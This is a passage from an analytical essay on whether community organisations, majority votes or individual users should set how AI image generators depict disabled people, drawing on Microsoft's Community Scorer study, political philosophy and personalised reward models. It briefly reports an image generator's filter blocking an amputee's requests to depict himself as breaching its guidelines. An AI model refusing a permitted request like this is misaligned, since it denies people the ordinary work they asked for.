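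To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting pictures. The team measured agreement between scorer and lead with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of pictures they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

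| Measure | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.50 means that the scorer ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the US lead, and a tau of 0.22 means that it ordered 61% the same way as the vision-impairment lead. Random ordering would match 50%. So the scorer learned a good deal about the US lead's judgement but little about the vision-impairment lead's.

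The HPSv2 row best supports the organisation view. HPSv2 is a model built from a large number of comparisons by ordinary people, and its scores were almost unrelated to the short-stature lead's ratings. Developers who rely on general preferences will therefore learn very little about what she considers a good picture.

The comparison with LLaVAScore is less impressive. LLaVAScore uses an AI model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, with no data from these communities. The Community Scorer did better in all three cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the team corrected for three comparisons. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, and the corrected threshold was about 0.017. The abstract's claim that the scorers align "significantly better" than other widely used measures is too strong, although the scorers did significantly outperform an untrained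 version of the same Phi-4 model. The gain over LLaVAScore may well be real, since a test with so few pictures could miss it, but a developer should want a larger test before relying on it.

The team also tested the scorers as filters, which is one way a company might use them. The filter kept only pictures that the scorer rated 4 or higher. The untrained model let through 95–100% of the pictures that the leads rated as bad (1 or 2). The Community Scorers let through 20–50% of these and kept 69–90% of the good ones. That would noticeably improve what users see, although the untrained model was a weak baseline because it accepted nearly everything.

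A scorer could also take fairly little work to make. Its performance levelled off at around 300 ratings, which one person can manage, whereas Arena's general reward model used about 5 million votes.

### Whose judgement did it learn?

The team calls the leads' scores "community ratings", but no one else in the three communities rated the pictures. Even if the scorer matched the leads perfectly, that would show only that software can imitate their ratings. To find out whether those ratings match each community's view, the team would have to ask other members to rate the same pictures.

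The vision-impairment lead rated some pictures again six months later. The researchers compared his two sets of ratings using weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa between his two sets was 0.54, which the researchers call moderate. The scorer's agreement with him on the same measure was 0.24.

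Most of his changes were of one point, and he often lowered a rating because he noticed something he had missed, such as a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The researchers reasonably conclude that he had become a more careful judge, but the scorer presumably learned from his earlier, less careful ratings. A second rater might have noticed such errors in the first round.

The researchers suggest that the pattern is weaker in this community's results because its members' preferences vary more. That may be true, but one man gave all the ratings, so they can't show differences between members. His inconsistency would explain the weaker pattern just as well.

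The leads also did not see every picture. To spare them distress, researchers with expertise in disability first removed images they considered offensive, including violent or sexual pictures, malformed bodies and people with dwarfism drawn as elves. Few people would object to that. But the researchers also removed pictures with "total erasure" of the disability. That makes sense for dwarfism, but whether a picture has to make blindness visible is a matter of emphasis, and Microsoft's researchers partly decided it before the lead began.

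They made another small decision when they wrote the test prompts. The Kenyan short-stature organisation and the US organisation got the same 40 prompts, most of which used the word the US lead had chosen, "dwarfism".

### Who made the lead a representative?

*Measuring Preferred Representation* relies on Coyne's authority model and argues that the leads earned their authority through months of consultation rather than an election. According to Thieme and colleagues, each lead volunteered for the project. One had helped found her organisation 12 years earlier, while another was an administrative manager who had worked for hers for a year and a half.

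The philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, examines people in a similar position, called informal political representatives. An audience treats them as speaking for a group, although no systematic procedure selected them. In 1895 Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white Southerners that agitating for social equality was folly. Georgia's governor had introduced him as a representative of Black Americans, and the audience accepted this. W. E. B. Du Bois later complained that white Southerners had been only too willing to take up such modest demands. On Salkin's account, Washington's audiences made him a representative, and they did not need the consent of the people he spoke for.

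In Microsoft's project, the audience is Microsoft. When the company treats one person's ratings as a community's, that person becomes the community's representative in the model, whatever the other members think. The leads have a better claim to represent their communities than Washington had, because they work within organisations. Salkin regards formality as a matter of degree, which depends on how clearly a group has authorised its representative, how well defined its membership is, whether members can hold the representative to account, and whether written norms govern the role. The US organisation has a clearly defined membership, since people pay to join. Authorisation is less clear in all three organisations. Accountability is also doubtful, because a member who disagrees with a rating may find it hard to get it changed once a model has learned from it.

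Salkin accepts that unelected people may speak for others, because marginalised groups often have no elected representative who will take up their cause, and an informal one may be the only one they have. Such a representative must consult the group, welcome criticism, be open about what they are doing, and train possible successors so that the group doesn't depend on them. They must make their best efforts to consult, but they don't need to establish a majority, which may be impossible when nobody knows how large the group is.

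The leads did quite well by that standard. The short-stature lead consulted 57 people. After his workshop, the vision-impairment lead visited urban and rural schools and colleges, and he consulted more than 50 people in all. The leads did worse on Salkin's last duty, because a scorer trained on one person's ratings makes the group depend completely on that person.

Salkin's account also applies to the dispute over rural pictures. It holds that representatives owe their group "justice without", which means advancing its cause before outsiders, and "democracy within", which means treating its members as equals. The city members worried that a picture of a blind person in a village might confirm outsiders' prejudices, while the rural members had a claim to equal treatment. When the two duties conflict, Salkin gives priority to equal treatment unless there is a special justification not to. On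 this view, the lead was right to ask the people who were missing.

### The people who weren't in the room

Other members were missing too. The vision-impairment organisation exists to help children and young adults succeed in education, yet no younger children or students attended its workshop. The short-stature organisation's consultation included no elderly members. In the United States, the lead met five board members and then held an online meeting with 18 board members and committee chairs. LGBTQ members, the organisation's inclusion director and its young adults coordinator were absent.

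The American consultation changed the lead's themes the least of the three. She may have judged her community correctly from the start. But people who run an organisation together may also share a view of it that ordinary members do not, and a meeting of officers is a poor way to find out whether members agree.

Salkin calls this the charge of elitism: representatives are often better off than the people they represent and assume that everyone's interests are the same. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker criticised the Southern Christian Leadership Conference for concentrating on voting and public accommodations while ignoring destitute sharecroppers, some of whom could hardly afford a bus fare. On this point Salkin cites, among others, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, known for his work on "elite capture", in which the best-placed members of a group gain control of attention or resources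 meant for all of it. This can happen without bad faith, for example because a professional in Nairobi can attend a full-day workshop there more easily than a farmer can.

Elite capture can also follow from how people look. Inckle, who has been disabled all her life, used crutches before she became a full-time wheelchair user. She writes that her wheelchair gives her a political legitimacy in disability forums that she lacked before, and that disabled people without wheelchairs still lack (Inckle and colleagues). If organisations choose their spokespeople in a similar way, the people who judge AI pictures may be those who resemble the default depiction.

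Some members of these organisations are not disabled. Many in the US organisation are average-height relatives of people with dwarfism. The vision-impairment lead counted sighted teachers and students as part of his community, and one of the photographs he chose showed a technician repairing Braille machines. A critic could object that a parent's idea of a good picture is not the child's. Defenders can answer that somebody has to speak for a toddler, that families belong in a truthful account of people's lives, and that the vast majority of the people the US lead consulted did have dwarfism. These are fair replies, but they would not help much in a dispute between average-height parents and adults with dwarfism, where the organisation's view might depend on which side had more members.

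Defenders also reply more generally that every method leaves people out, and that an organisation is unusually well placed to notice who is missing. Its staff speak local languages and know which members are hard to reach. Thieme and colleagues could list the absent groups because the organisations knew who they were. An anonymous annotator pool also leaves groups out, but a developer who knows little about the annotators can't tell which ones.

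Organisations could also fix several of these faults while keeping the approach. Members could elect their leads, as workers elect someone to negotiate with an employer. Salkin warns that formal procedures are expensive and tend to limit the number of representatives, whereas a varied group may benefit from several who disagree in public. It would be simpler for each organisation to appoint three or four leads and publish their separate ratings. This would show where the leads disagree, although somebody would then have to decide what to do about it.

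A harder problem is that developers choose the organisations. Microsoft selected these three partly because its own tests had shown that image models depicted their communities particularly badly. That is a sensible reason, and nothing suggests that the company was looking for agreeable partners. But when two organisations claim to speak for the same people and want different pictures, a developer that picks one of them in effect decides how those people are depicted. Training a separate scorer for each organisation would avoid that choice only when users specify which organisation's standards to apply.

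### Does a group have a right to its own image?

The arguments for organisations so far have been that they are better informed and more accountable than a crowd. A different argument is that the decision belongs to the group whether or not it judges well. In *Cultural Appropriation and the Intimacy of Groups*, the philosophers Nguyen and Strohl use a similar idea to explain why outsiders should sometimes not borrow a group's hairstyles, clothes or music.

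Nguyen and Strohl use a couple's love letters as their model. The couple decide whether a friend may read the letters, and they don't have to give a reason or prove that it would harm them. Nguyen and Strohl argue that larger groups also have practices that bind them together, and that these give the group a similar prerogative. Often, whether borrowing such a practice is wrong is not settled in advance. They write, "It depends on what the group decides together." The group's wishes can be overridden, but they carry extra weight when the group is oppressed, because self-determination then matters more.

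This would considerably strengthen the case for letting the group's organisations decide, since an organisation gives a scattered group a way to decide together. The US lead would also need to show only that her community had chosen the name "people with dwarfism", not that it was the best one.

The argument does not automatically extend to pictures, because Nguyen and Strohl set aside cases in which someone takes another group as a subject, as an image generator does, though they think their account would be a promising place to start. They also limit the prerogative to practices that express a group's common identity. The US organisation's conferences may qualify, but wearing a hearing aid to hear better probably doesn't, and a person with chronic pain may share no practices with other people who have it.

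Nguyen and Strohl also don't think that outsiders should obey whichever members object. In 2015 the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston invited visitors to try on kimonos in front of a Monet painting of a woman wearing one. A small, multi-ethnic group protested, Japanese counter-protesters defended the event, and the museum stopped offering the kimonos. Nguyen and Strohl take no position on whether it should have, but they object to the procedure, because automatically deferring to the most restrictive voices gives a few people a veto over the rest of their group. By the same reasoning, Microsoft would have been wrong to drop rural pictures simply because some members in Nairobi disliked them. A lead's ratings carry the group's authority only to the extent that the group has actually made a decision.

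Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, accepts much of this account but says that a group's settled beliefs can be wrong about whether outsiders have breached its intimacy. Groups can certainly be wrong about simpler matters, as the vision-impairment organisation was about farmers.

A defender of organisations can concede that. Nguyen and Strohl note that it is paternalistic for an outsider to try to stop a couple from publishing their own letters in order to protect the couple's privacy, and disabled people have had more than enough of others deciding what is good for them. On this view, the mistake about farmers was the organisation's to make and to correct, which it did about four weeks after its lead discussed the dispute with the researchers. A Community Scorer would reflect such a correction only after somebody collected new ratings and retrained it. If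 Microsoft controlled the training, the organisation would need Microsoft's cooperation each time it changed its mind.

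## The view that a majority of the people depicted should decide

In Microsoft's project, one woman's ratings stood in for an organisation with more than 7,500 paying members. A developer could instead show the same pictures to several hundred people with dwarfism, whether or not they belong to an organisation, and train on whatever most of them prefer. One argument for this is that everyone in the group has an equal claim to a say, and the other is that people in the group know things outsiders don't. People often treat these as one argument, but they require different annotators and different questions.

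### An equal say

A picture of a person with dwarfism can affect how strangers treat anyone with dwarfism, including people who never joined an organisation. If no one with dwarfism has a better claim than another to decide how the group appears, letting one person decide needs a special justification.

A 1952 theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May supports letting a majority decide. May proved that, when a group chooses between two options, only majority rule treats every voter alike, favours neither option in advance, and always lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. A rule that kept the wheelchair as the default depiction unless two-thirds of disabled people voted against it, for example, would favour the wheelchair. May's result applies directly to pairwise comparisons, since each is a choice between two options.

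A whole community can't vote on thousands of pictures, so a developer would have to draw a sample. Coyne observes that people recoil from giving one randomly chosen person much authority over them, but can more easily accept it from a random, representative group. On the equality argument, the developer should therefore draw the sample at random from the whole community and ask what the system should do. The knowledge argument would allow the developer to leave out badly informed members and ask about matters of fact.

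### What members notice

The knowledge argument draws on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1970s onwards. It holds that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that people in a disadvantaged position sometimes understand it better than others do. A wheelchair user has to know which shops have a step at the door, while other customers may never have noticed it. Many standpoint theorists add that people have to gain this advantage by reflecting on their experience, often together. The theory therefore offers imperfect support for majority voting, since annotators who work alone don't reflect together.

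Tang and colleagues discuss "cripistemology", the knowledge that comes from living with a disability. They object that AI systems for blind people often learn from sighted people's descriptions and neglect blind people's own ways of making sense of their surroundings.

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, give an example of what outsiders miss. They asked ten blind and low-vision people in the UK what makes a good picture of a guide cane or a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille. They also had the AI model GPT-4o write criteria. GPT-4o's list for the notetaker required "a display for visual feedback", which a blind person could not use. The participants considered how someone would hold the cane and whether the braille was readable by touch. They also rejected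 canes that looked like wooden walking sticks, which they associated with sighted people.

### How insiders and outsiders rate

For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Hall, Bell and colleagues collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotators looked at real photographs and AI-generated pictures of six everyday subjects, such as cars, dogs and cooking pots. In one task, they said which regions had objects and backgrounds like those in the picture. People recognised real photographs of their own region as representative more often than outsiders did. Outsiders more often accepted stereotypes as representative, such as very basic cooking pots for Southeast Asia or rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa.

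Thieme and colleagues cite this study as evidence that outsiders "tended to favor" exaggerated images. That is a little too strong, because the annotators in this task judged where a picture might come from, not which picture they liked, and the overall results for AI-generated pictures were mixed. Only one person from each region judged each picture, so the study can't show how well a majority of insiders would do.

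Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, studied ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, in text instead of pictures. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans, along with several AI models, to rate social media comments for ableism on a ten-point scale. The researchers had classed 175 of the 200 comments as ableist and 25 as not.

| Rater | Average for ableist comments | Average for other comments |
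|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 |

Disabled people gave the ableist comments higher scores than non-disabled people did, but the two groups scored the other comments almost identically. So the disabled raters were not harsher in general. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers searched for comments that disabled people had already called out.

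The AI models underrated the harm in some comments and overrated it in others. Gemini gave a toxicity score of 2.60 to a comment praising a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see", while disabled people gave it 8.40. Claude gave an ableism score of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

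Human outsiders can also err in both directions. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people in the United States judged 6,822 posts about eight groups, which did not include disabled people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that insiders saw. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' scores by a fixed amount and has to ask insiders.

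Newer work makes it less clear that the developer needs to count group members' votes. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) wrote guidelines on harmful pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism, which two disability organisations checked and refined. Five researchers with long experience of these communities then labelled 2,400 AI-generated images that standard safety filters had passed. About 35% broke the guidelines, for instance by giving a woman with dwarfism a beard. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 images, they agreed substantially on pictures of blind people and almost perfectly on pictures of people with dwarfism. This suggests that once members have written down what they know, a few informed people can apply at least the clearest parts without a vote.

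AI models may be able to apply some of it too. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist phrases in short stories and suggest corrections. The team combined the answers into one commentary per story. More than 100 other disabled people then compared these with commentaries by GPT-4o, believing that an AI had written both. They agreed with the two equally often, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's, largely because of its style, and 23.4% preferred the human one. GPT-4o had also drafted summaries for the human commentary, which the researchers corrected against the original answers, so the comparison didn't fully separate human work from AI work.

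### When a majority is probably right

Insiders also disagree with one another. In Smith and colleagues' study, agreement within the seven disability groups was generally low, with kappas between 0.18 and 0.40. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21 on a similar scale. The study had only 21 annotators, but the result is a reason not to treat any one member as a reliable guide.

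If members disagree because some of them are mistaken about a fact, counting votes can help a great deal, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct and each judge, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority is right about 65% of the time with three judges, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. On average, about 61 of the 101 judges vote correctly, and the number is usually within about five of that, so it rarely falls below the 51 needed to win.

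Under the knowledge argument, this result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, is a reason to consult many members rather than one community lead. It also explains why a large pool of outsiders can be worse than a small one. If each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because most people think a guide cane looks like a walking stick, a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 2% of the time, and adding more such judges lowers that figure further.

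The theorem assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, but real annotators often share influences. Some of Hall and colleagues' annotators looked pictures up on Google, and two people who see the same search results may make the same mistake. Suppose a common stereotype misleads judges about a fifth of the pictures, so that each judge has a 40% chance of being right about those and a 65% chance of being right about the rest. The average judge is still right 60% of the time. But the majority of 101 judges will now be right only about 80% of the time, even if a thousand more are recruited, because it will get nearly all of the misleading pictures wrong.

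The theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer. Whether a person in a picture is holding a white cane properly has one, but whether a chatbot should say "disabled people" or "people with disabilities" may not. If 61 of 101 randomly chosen members prefer "disabled people", a developer can infer that between about 51% and 70% of the whole group do. This is useful evidence of what most members want, but it doesn't give the 61 a 98% chance of being right if the question has no correct answer. In a dispute over identity, the case for following the majority therefore has to rest on equality.

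### Members who lose every time

Equality is a weaker reason to follow the majority if the same people always lose. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, participants disagreed about whether a guide cane in a picture could have red tape on it. In Britain, red bands on a white cane conventionally mean that the user is deaf as well as blind. Deafblind people are a small minority of blind people, so if most of the others thought the red looked wrong, deafblind people could lose the vote on every picture of a cane, even though their votes counted equally.

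Coyne thinks that people who lose on one question need chances to win on others. Deafblind people might still have those chances, for example on whether to show blind people in hospitals. A developer could check this by looking at how the same annotators vote across many pictures. If the same people keep losing, the developer could let only deafblind people vote on pictures of deafblind people, but that doesn't settle what to show when a user asks for "a blind person".

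A better reply is to have members vote on the mix of pictures instead of on each picture. A majority that would choose a plain white cane every time might agree that one picture in twenty should show a cane with red bands. If the majority refused, a developer who wanted to protect the minority would have to give the minority's votes extra weight. Coyne allows for weighting by group membership, but weighting gives up the equality that made majority rule attractive.

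It's also hard to guess who the permanent minority would be. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite US figures in which more adults have cognitive disabilities than mobility disabilities. Wheelchair users could easily be outnumbered in a random sample of disabled Americans, so a majority vote might well end the default of depicting disabled people in wheelchairs.

### A mild majority against a few who mind a great deal

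In May's theorem, each vote records only which option the voter prefers, so a weak preference counts as much as a strong one. In one story from Smith and colleagues' study, a blind character named Emily "felt a sense of accomplishment" at the smell of fresh coffee. A third of participants called the line ableist, and some objected that it praised her for an everyday task and treated her like a child. A majority vote would have kept the line, even though the other two-thirds would presumably have lost very little if Emily had felt calm instead.

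A defender of majority rule can answer that strength of feeling is difficult to compare between people and easy to exaggerate. Annotators would have a reason to exaggerate if they learned that strong objections counted for more. A developer could instead set a lower threshold for removing harmful material. Smith and colleagues did something like this when they kept every phrase that at least two participants had flagged for a similar reason. But a low threshold gives a few members a veto, which Nguyen and Strohl objected to in the kimono dispute. Such a veto may be reasonable for one ableist phrase, which the writer can easily replace, but much less so for a whole subject such as blind people farming.

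### Who gets a vote?

Before a group can vote, somebody has to decide who belongs to it, and the group can't decide this by voting because it would first need to know who may vote. Tang and colleagues point out that the choice of diagnostic standard affects who counts as disabled. Letting people identify themselves avoids relying on doctors, but it doesn't settle which group they belong to. About three-quarters of the people who marked up Smith and colleagues' stories had more than one disability. Each could take only one of the seven surveys, so a blind autistic person could vote as a blind person or as an autistic person, but not as both.

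The majority view can also depend on which countries are included. Phutane and Vashistha (2025), in *Disability Across Cultures*, compared ratings by 45 disabled people in India and 130 in the United States. The Indian participants rated ableist comments 6.97 for ableism on average, compared with 6.47 among the Americans. They also gave higher scores to comments that weren't ableist, so they may have used the scale differently. But in their explanations, they also paid more attention to the speaker's intentions and were more interested in educating the speaker. Phutane and Vashistha cite a World Health Organization estimate that 80% of disabled people live in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. If every disabled person in the world had an equal vote, Americans would usually lose when they disagreed with the Global South. Separate national votes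 would avoid that, but someone would have to decide to divide the vote by country.

Thieme and colleagues worked with organisations partly because these have defined memberships, so the researchers did not have to assume that people share an identity just because they share a disability. A developer could use the membership lists, but that would exclude the people outside organisations whom the majority view is meant to include.

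Supporters of majority rule can fairly reply that individual votes at least let a developer test how much the group's boundary matters. For example, the developer could count the votes on how to depict a person with dwarfism twice, once including the votes of average-height relatives and once excluding them. If the same picture wins both times, nobody needs to settle whether the relatives are members of the group. If the result changes, the developer has to decide whether to count relatives' votes, such as a mother's vote on how to depict someone like her child.

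## The view that each person should decide, for themselves or for the picture they request

A vote may be unnecessary if everyone can have a different picture, which is possible with an image generator that makes a new picture for every request but not with a town's single mural. People who want individuals to decide make two claims that are easy to confuse: that people should control pictures of themselves, and that users should control the pictures they ask for.

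Users may claim control over the pictures they request, and people may claim control over pictures of themselves. These claims agree when a woman requests her own portrait, but they can conflict when a user requests a picture of someone else. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, discovered that an AI-edited workplace photograph had smoothed away the signs of it. Suppose a colleague had made the edit and liked the result. The first claim would let the colleague keep the smooth face, while the second would let Morgan insist on her own. Most people would probably side with Morgan, which suggests that the second claim is stronger.

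### How disabled people choose to appear

Studies of avatars in virtual reality show how disabled people choose to depict themselves. Gualano, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *I Try to Represent Myself as I Am*, studied 15 people who had 22 invisible disabilities between them. The participants wanted some public signs of disability, which other people would recognise, and some private ones, which a stranger might see without understanding. The researchers classed one participant as an Activist, one as a Non-Discloser, and the other 13 as Situational Disclosers, whose choice depended on where they were and who was with them. Participants also wanted to be able to switch the signs on and off.

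According to *Inclusive Avatar Guidelines for People with Disabilities* (2025), people with invisible disabilities also wanted to use an avatar's facial expressions and body language to show their condition as it changed, which a fixed symbol couldn't do.

*It's Just Part of Me* (2022) found similar variety among people with sensory disabilities. Many gave their avatars a sign of their disability, while four hid it so that it wouldn't overshadow their abilities. Some had kept their disability off social media because mentioning it there felt like "showing off", but found it more natural to show it through an avatar.

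These studies mostly asked people what they wanted. In *Is it Part of Me?*, Angerbauer, Van Wagoner and colleagues (2024) had 26 disabled people try using avatars that showed a sign of disability for two weeks in VRChat, a virtual world where strangers meet and talk. Each participant picked a ready-made avatar with a cane, walker or wheelchair, or with a sunflower patch based on a real lanyard that signals a hidden disability, and could switch the sign off. Afterwards, 11 said they would use such an avatar again, three would not, and 12 said it would depend on the situation. Only 26 of the 63 people the team invited finished the study, so it may understate how many would rather show nothing.

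Their experiences help explain why so many said it would depend. Seven people with visible signs reported bullying or rude comments, and strangers mockingly called one of them "Stephen Hawking". People who wore the sunflower had an easier time. A stranger asked one of them about it, turned out to have a hidden disability too, and became a friend. One participant whose avatar used a wheelchair would leave the wheelchair out in virtual dance clubs, where it made joining in hard, while another was disheartened that fantasy games had "no space for disabilities". The person who shows a sign of disability has to live with how others react to it, which is a good reason to let that person choose.

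A decision by a community lead or a majority vote would suit these people badly. One participant switched avatars because they "just wanted to be normal today". Another did not see disability as part of their personality, and a third still pictured themselves walking again. Angerbauer and colleagues attribute some of this to internalised ableism. They may be right, but that would not give anyone else the authority to put a wheelchair in someone's self-portrait.

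### When the model can't draw the person

Letting people decide how they are depicted helps little if the model can't produce the picture they request. Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer for Australia, was born without her left forearm. *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases* (Rufo, 2025) reports that Smith uploaded a photo of herself to an AI image generator in the summer of 2025. According to Digital Watch's *A Paralympian’s fight to be seen by AI*, she wanted a new headshot and told the system clearly about her arm, but every picture showed her with either two arms or a prosthesis. When she asked why, the chatbot replied that it lacked the data. This explanation is plausible because photographs of people with one forearm are rare, though a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence.

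Months later, after the press had covered the story, the same system drew her correctly. OpenAI confirmed that it had improved its models.

Andreas Onea, an Austrian, had the same trouble when he tried to join a craze for pictures of oneself as a toy action figure. Microsoft's *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* describes pictures that gave him two arms, half an arm or a shapeless stump. A filter presumably designed to prevent offensive pictures blocked some of his requests for a picture of himself, with a message that depicting an amputee would breach the guidelines.

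The problem has continued since the model that failed Jess Smith. Tech Times UK reports that, in tests in 2026, BBC Wales found that several AI tools removed visible differences from photographs. The problem also affects people who aren't disabled. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo* (2026), Mischa Anouk Smith describes an AI tool that altered her face when she had asked only for a dog. Reward models that favour attractive faces could be part of the cause, though we can't tell from these cases.

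None of these failures involved a disagreement between disabled people, because whether Jess Smith has a left forearm doesn't depend on any other amputee's opinion. Her case supports the modest demand that a model should be able to draw a person's body as that person describes it, which people on every side of the dispute could accept. But it doesn't help a developer decide which body the model should draw when a user asks for "a disabled person".

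### The case for letting users choose

The claim that users should control their own requests does apply to that prompt. Its supporters can point out that a picture may suit an advertisement but not a talk about disability, and only the user knows which they are making. Novelists and illustrators have also long depicted disabled people without anyone's permission, and critics have been free to object afterwards.

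*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) adds a numerical argument. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of people every time. A system that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that first learns which answer the person asking prefers could satisfy nearly everyone.

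The gain from choosing separately for each user depends on how much users disagree and how consistent each one is. Suppose 60% of users prefer a picture with a wheelchair and 40% prefer one without, and each user sticks to their preference nine times out of ten. Always showing the wheelchair then pleases the user 58% of the time, while choosing separately pleases them 90% of the time. If everyone preferred the wheelchair, choosing separately would gain nothing.

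### How a reward model learns one person's taste

A personalised reward model gives each user their own score for the same picture. Training a separate model for every user would take far too many labels, so Barreto and colleagues split the model in two. The shared part measures properties of each output, which they call reward features. The personal part is a list of weights that record how much a user likes or dislikes each feature. To get a user's score, the software multiplies each feature by that user's weight and adds up the results.

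An invented example uses two features, a visible device and an everyday activity. Picture A is a close-up of someone in a wheelchair. Picture B shows someone buying milk, with the wheelchair barely visible. Ana's weights are 2 for the device and 1 for the activity, while Ben's are −1 and 2.

| Picture | Visible device | Everyday activity | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
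| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The model turns the gap between two scores into a probability using the same kind of formula as ordinary reward models. It predicts that Ana will choose picture A 73% of the time and Ben only 12% of the time. A model that averaged their weights would score picture B higher and disappoint Ana.

In the real system, the software learns the features and each person's weights from many people's pairwise comparisons, without anyone naming the features. The developer has to record which comparisons came from the same person. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the software learns only that user's weights, which it can do from about 30 comparisons. An image generator could then use that user's scores to choose which picture to deliver.

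Barreto and colleagues tested the method on text. They simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, the model predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons. A more realistic test used existing reward models trained on human preferences in place of people, and the method matched or beat an ordinary reward model in most cases.

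Real people will be harder to predict than the simulated users, who never contradicted themselves. The lead of the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation agreed only moderately with his own ratings six months later. The avatar studies suggest another difficulty, because most of Gualano's participants wanted different things in different situations, while the model keeps one set of weights per person. It can take account of a situation that the prompt mentions, such as a job interview, but not one that the user leaves out.

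A developer also can't easily add personalisation to an ordinary reward model afterwards. When Barreto and colleagues took a model trained on pooled labels and adjusted only its last layer for each user, it did no better than the unadjusted model. Apparently, the model had not learned the features on which people differed. The team also proved a limit on how closely a model's measured error will match its error on new people. With a fixed number of annotators, some uncertainty remains however many comparisons each of them makes, and only more annotators can remove it. If hardly any annotators know how a blind person holds a Braille display, the model may never learn a feature for it, and adjusting the weights for a blind user then can't capture that user's preference about it.

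### What users choose

Personalisation will give users more of what they want, so their preferences matter. Mack and colleagues tested whether teaching people about stereotypes changes their choices, in the experiment with 103 people described earlier and in interviews with ten. People who read the one-page guide became less willing to use stereotyped images, by an average of 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Average willingness fell from 3.8 to 3.2 among those who saw only the guide, and from 4.2 to 3.6 among those who also saw an AI model's comments. The comments had no significant effect of their own.

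That effect is real but small, and it may be smaller outside the study, because participants had just read the guide and could see their first answers when they rated the images again. The AI comments could also mislead. They listed no stereotypes for 17 of the 50 images, although the researchers had found at least one in each. One participant raised their rating of such an image because the AI comments listed no problems with it.

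Some people understood the guide and still wanted the stereotype, because they wanted the person to "look" disabled. One nondisabled participant complained that a man with epilepsy "looks like nothing is wrong with him". Another participant would have preferred to see him having a seizure. Someone else objected to the whole exercise because "stereotypes aren't necessarily bad". More teaching might not change these people's choices, since they disagreed with the aim of avoiding stereotypes.

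The interviews showed that even a well-intentioned user may have little control over the picture. One woman had learned from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for a blind woman pouring milk this way and added more detail each time, but none of the five images showed the finger in the glass. The failures made her doubt what she had correctly learned, and she said, "maybe it's not a thing." Another interviewee asked for a person with one arm but got people in casts and slings, so he asked for a prosthetic arm instead, a request that partly reflected what the model could draw.

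Other interviewees lacked the words to describe what they wanted. One wanted a white cane for a blind person but got a walking frame with wheels, which he called a "stroller type deal". Interviewees suggested that the system ask follow-up questions or offer a collection of good examples. Either would help, but someone would have to write the questions or choose the examples.

### Pictures of nobody in particular

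Neither kind of control works well for generic pictures. Jess Smith can reject a picture because it doesn't look like her, but "a photo of a disabled person" depicts nobody in particular, so nobody has the same authority over it. Disabled people could argue that such a picture depicts all of them a little, so each should have a small say. But their views would then have to be combined, which leads back to organisations or votes.

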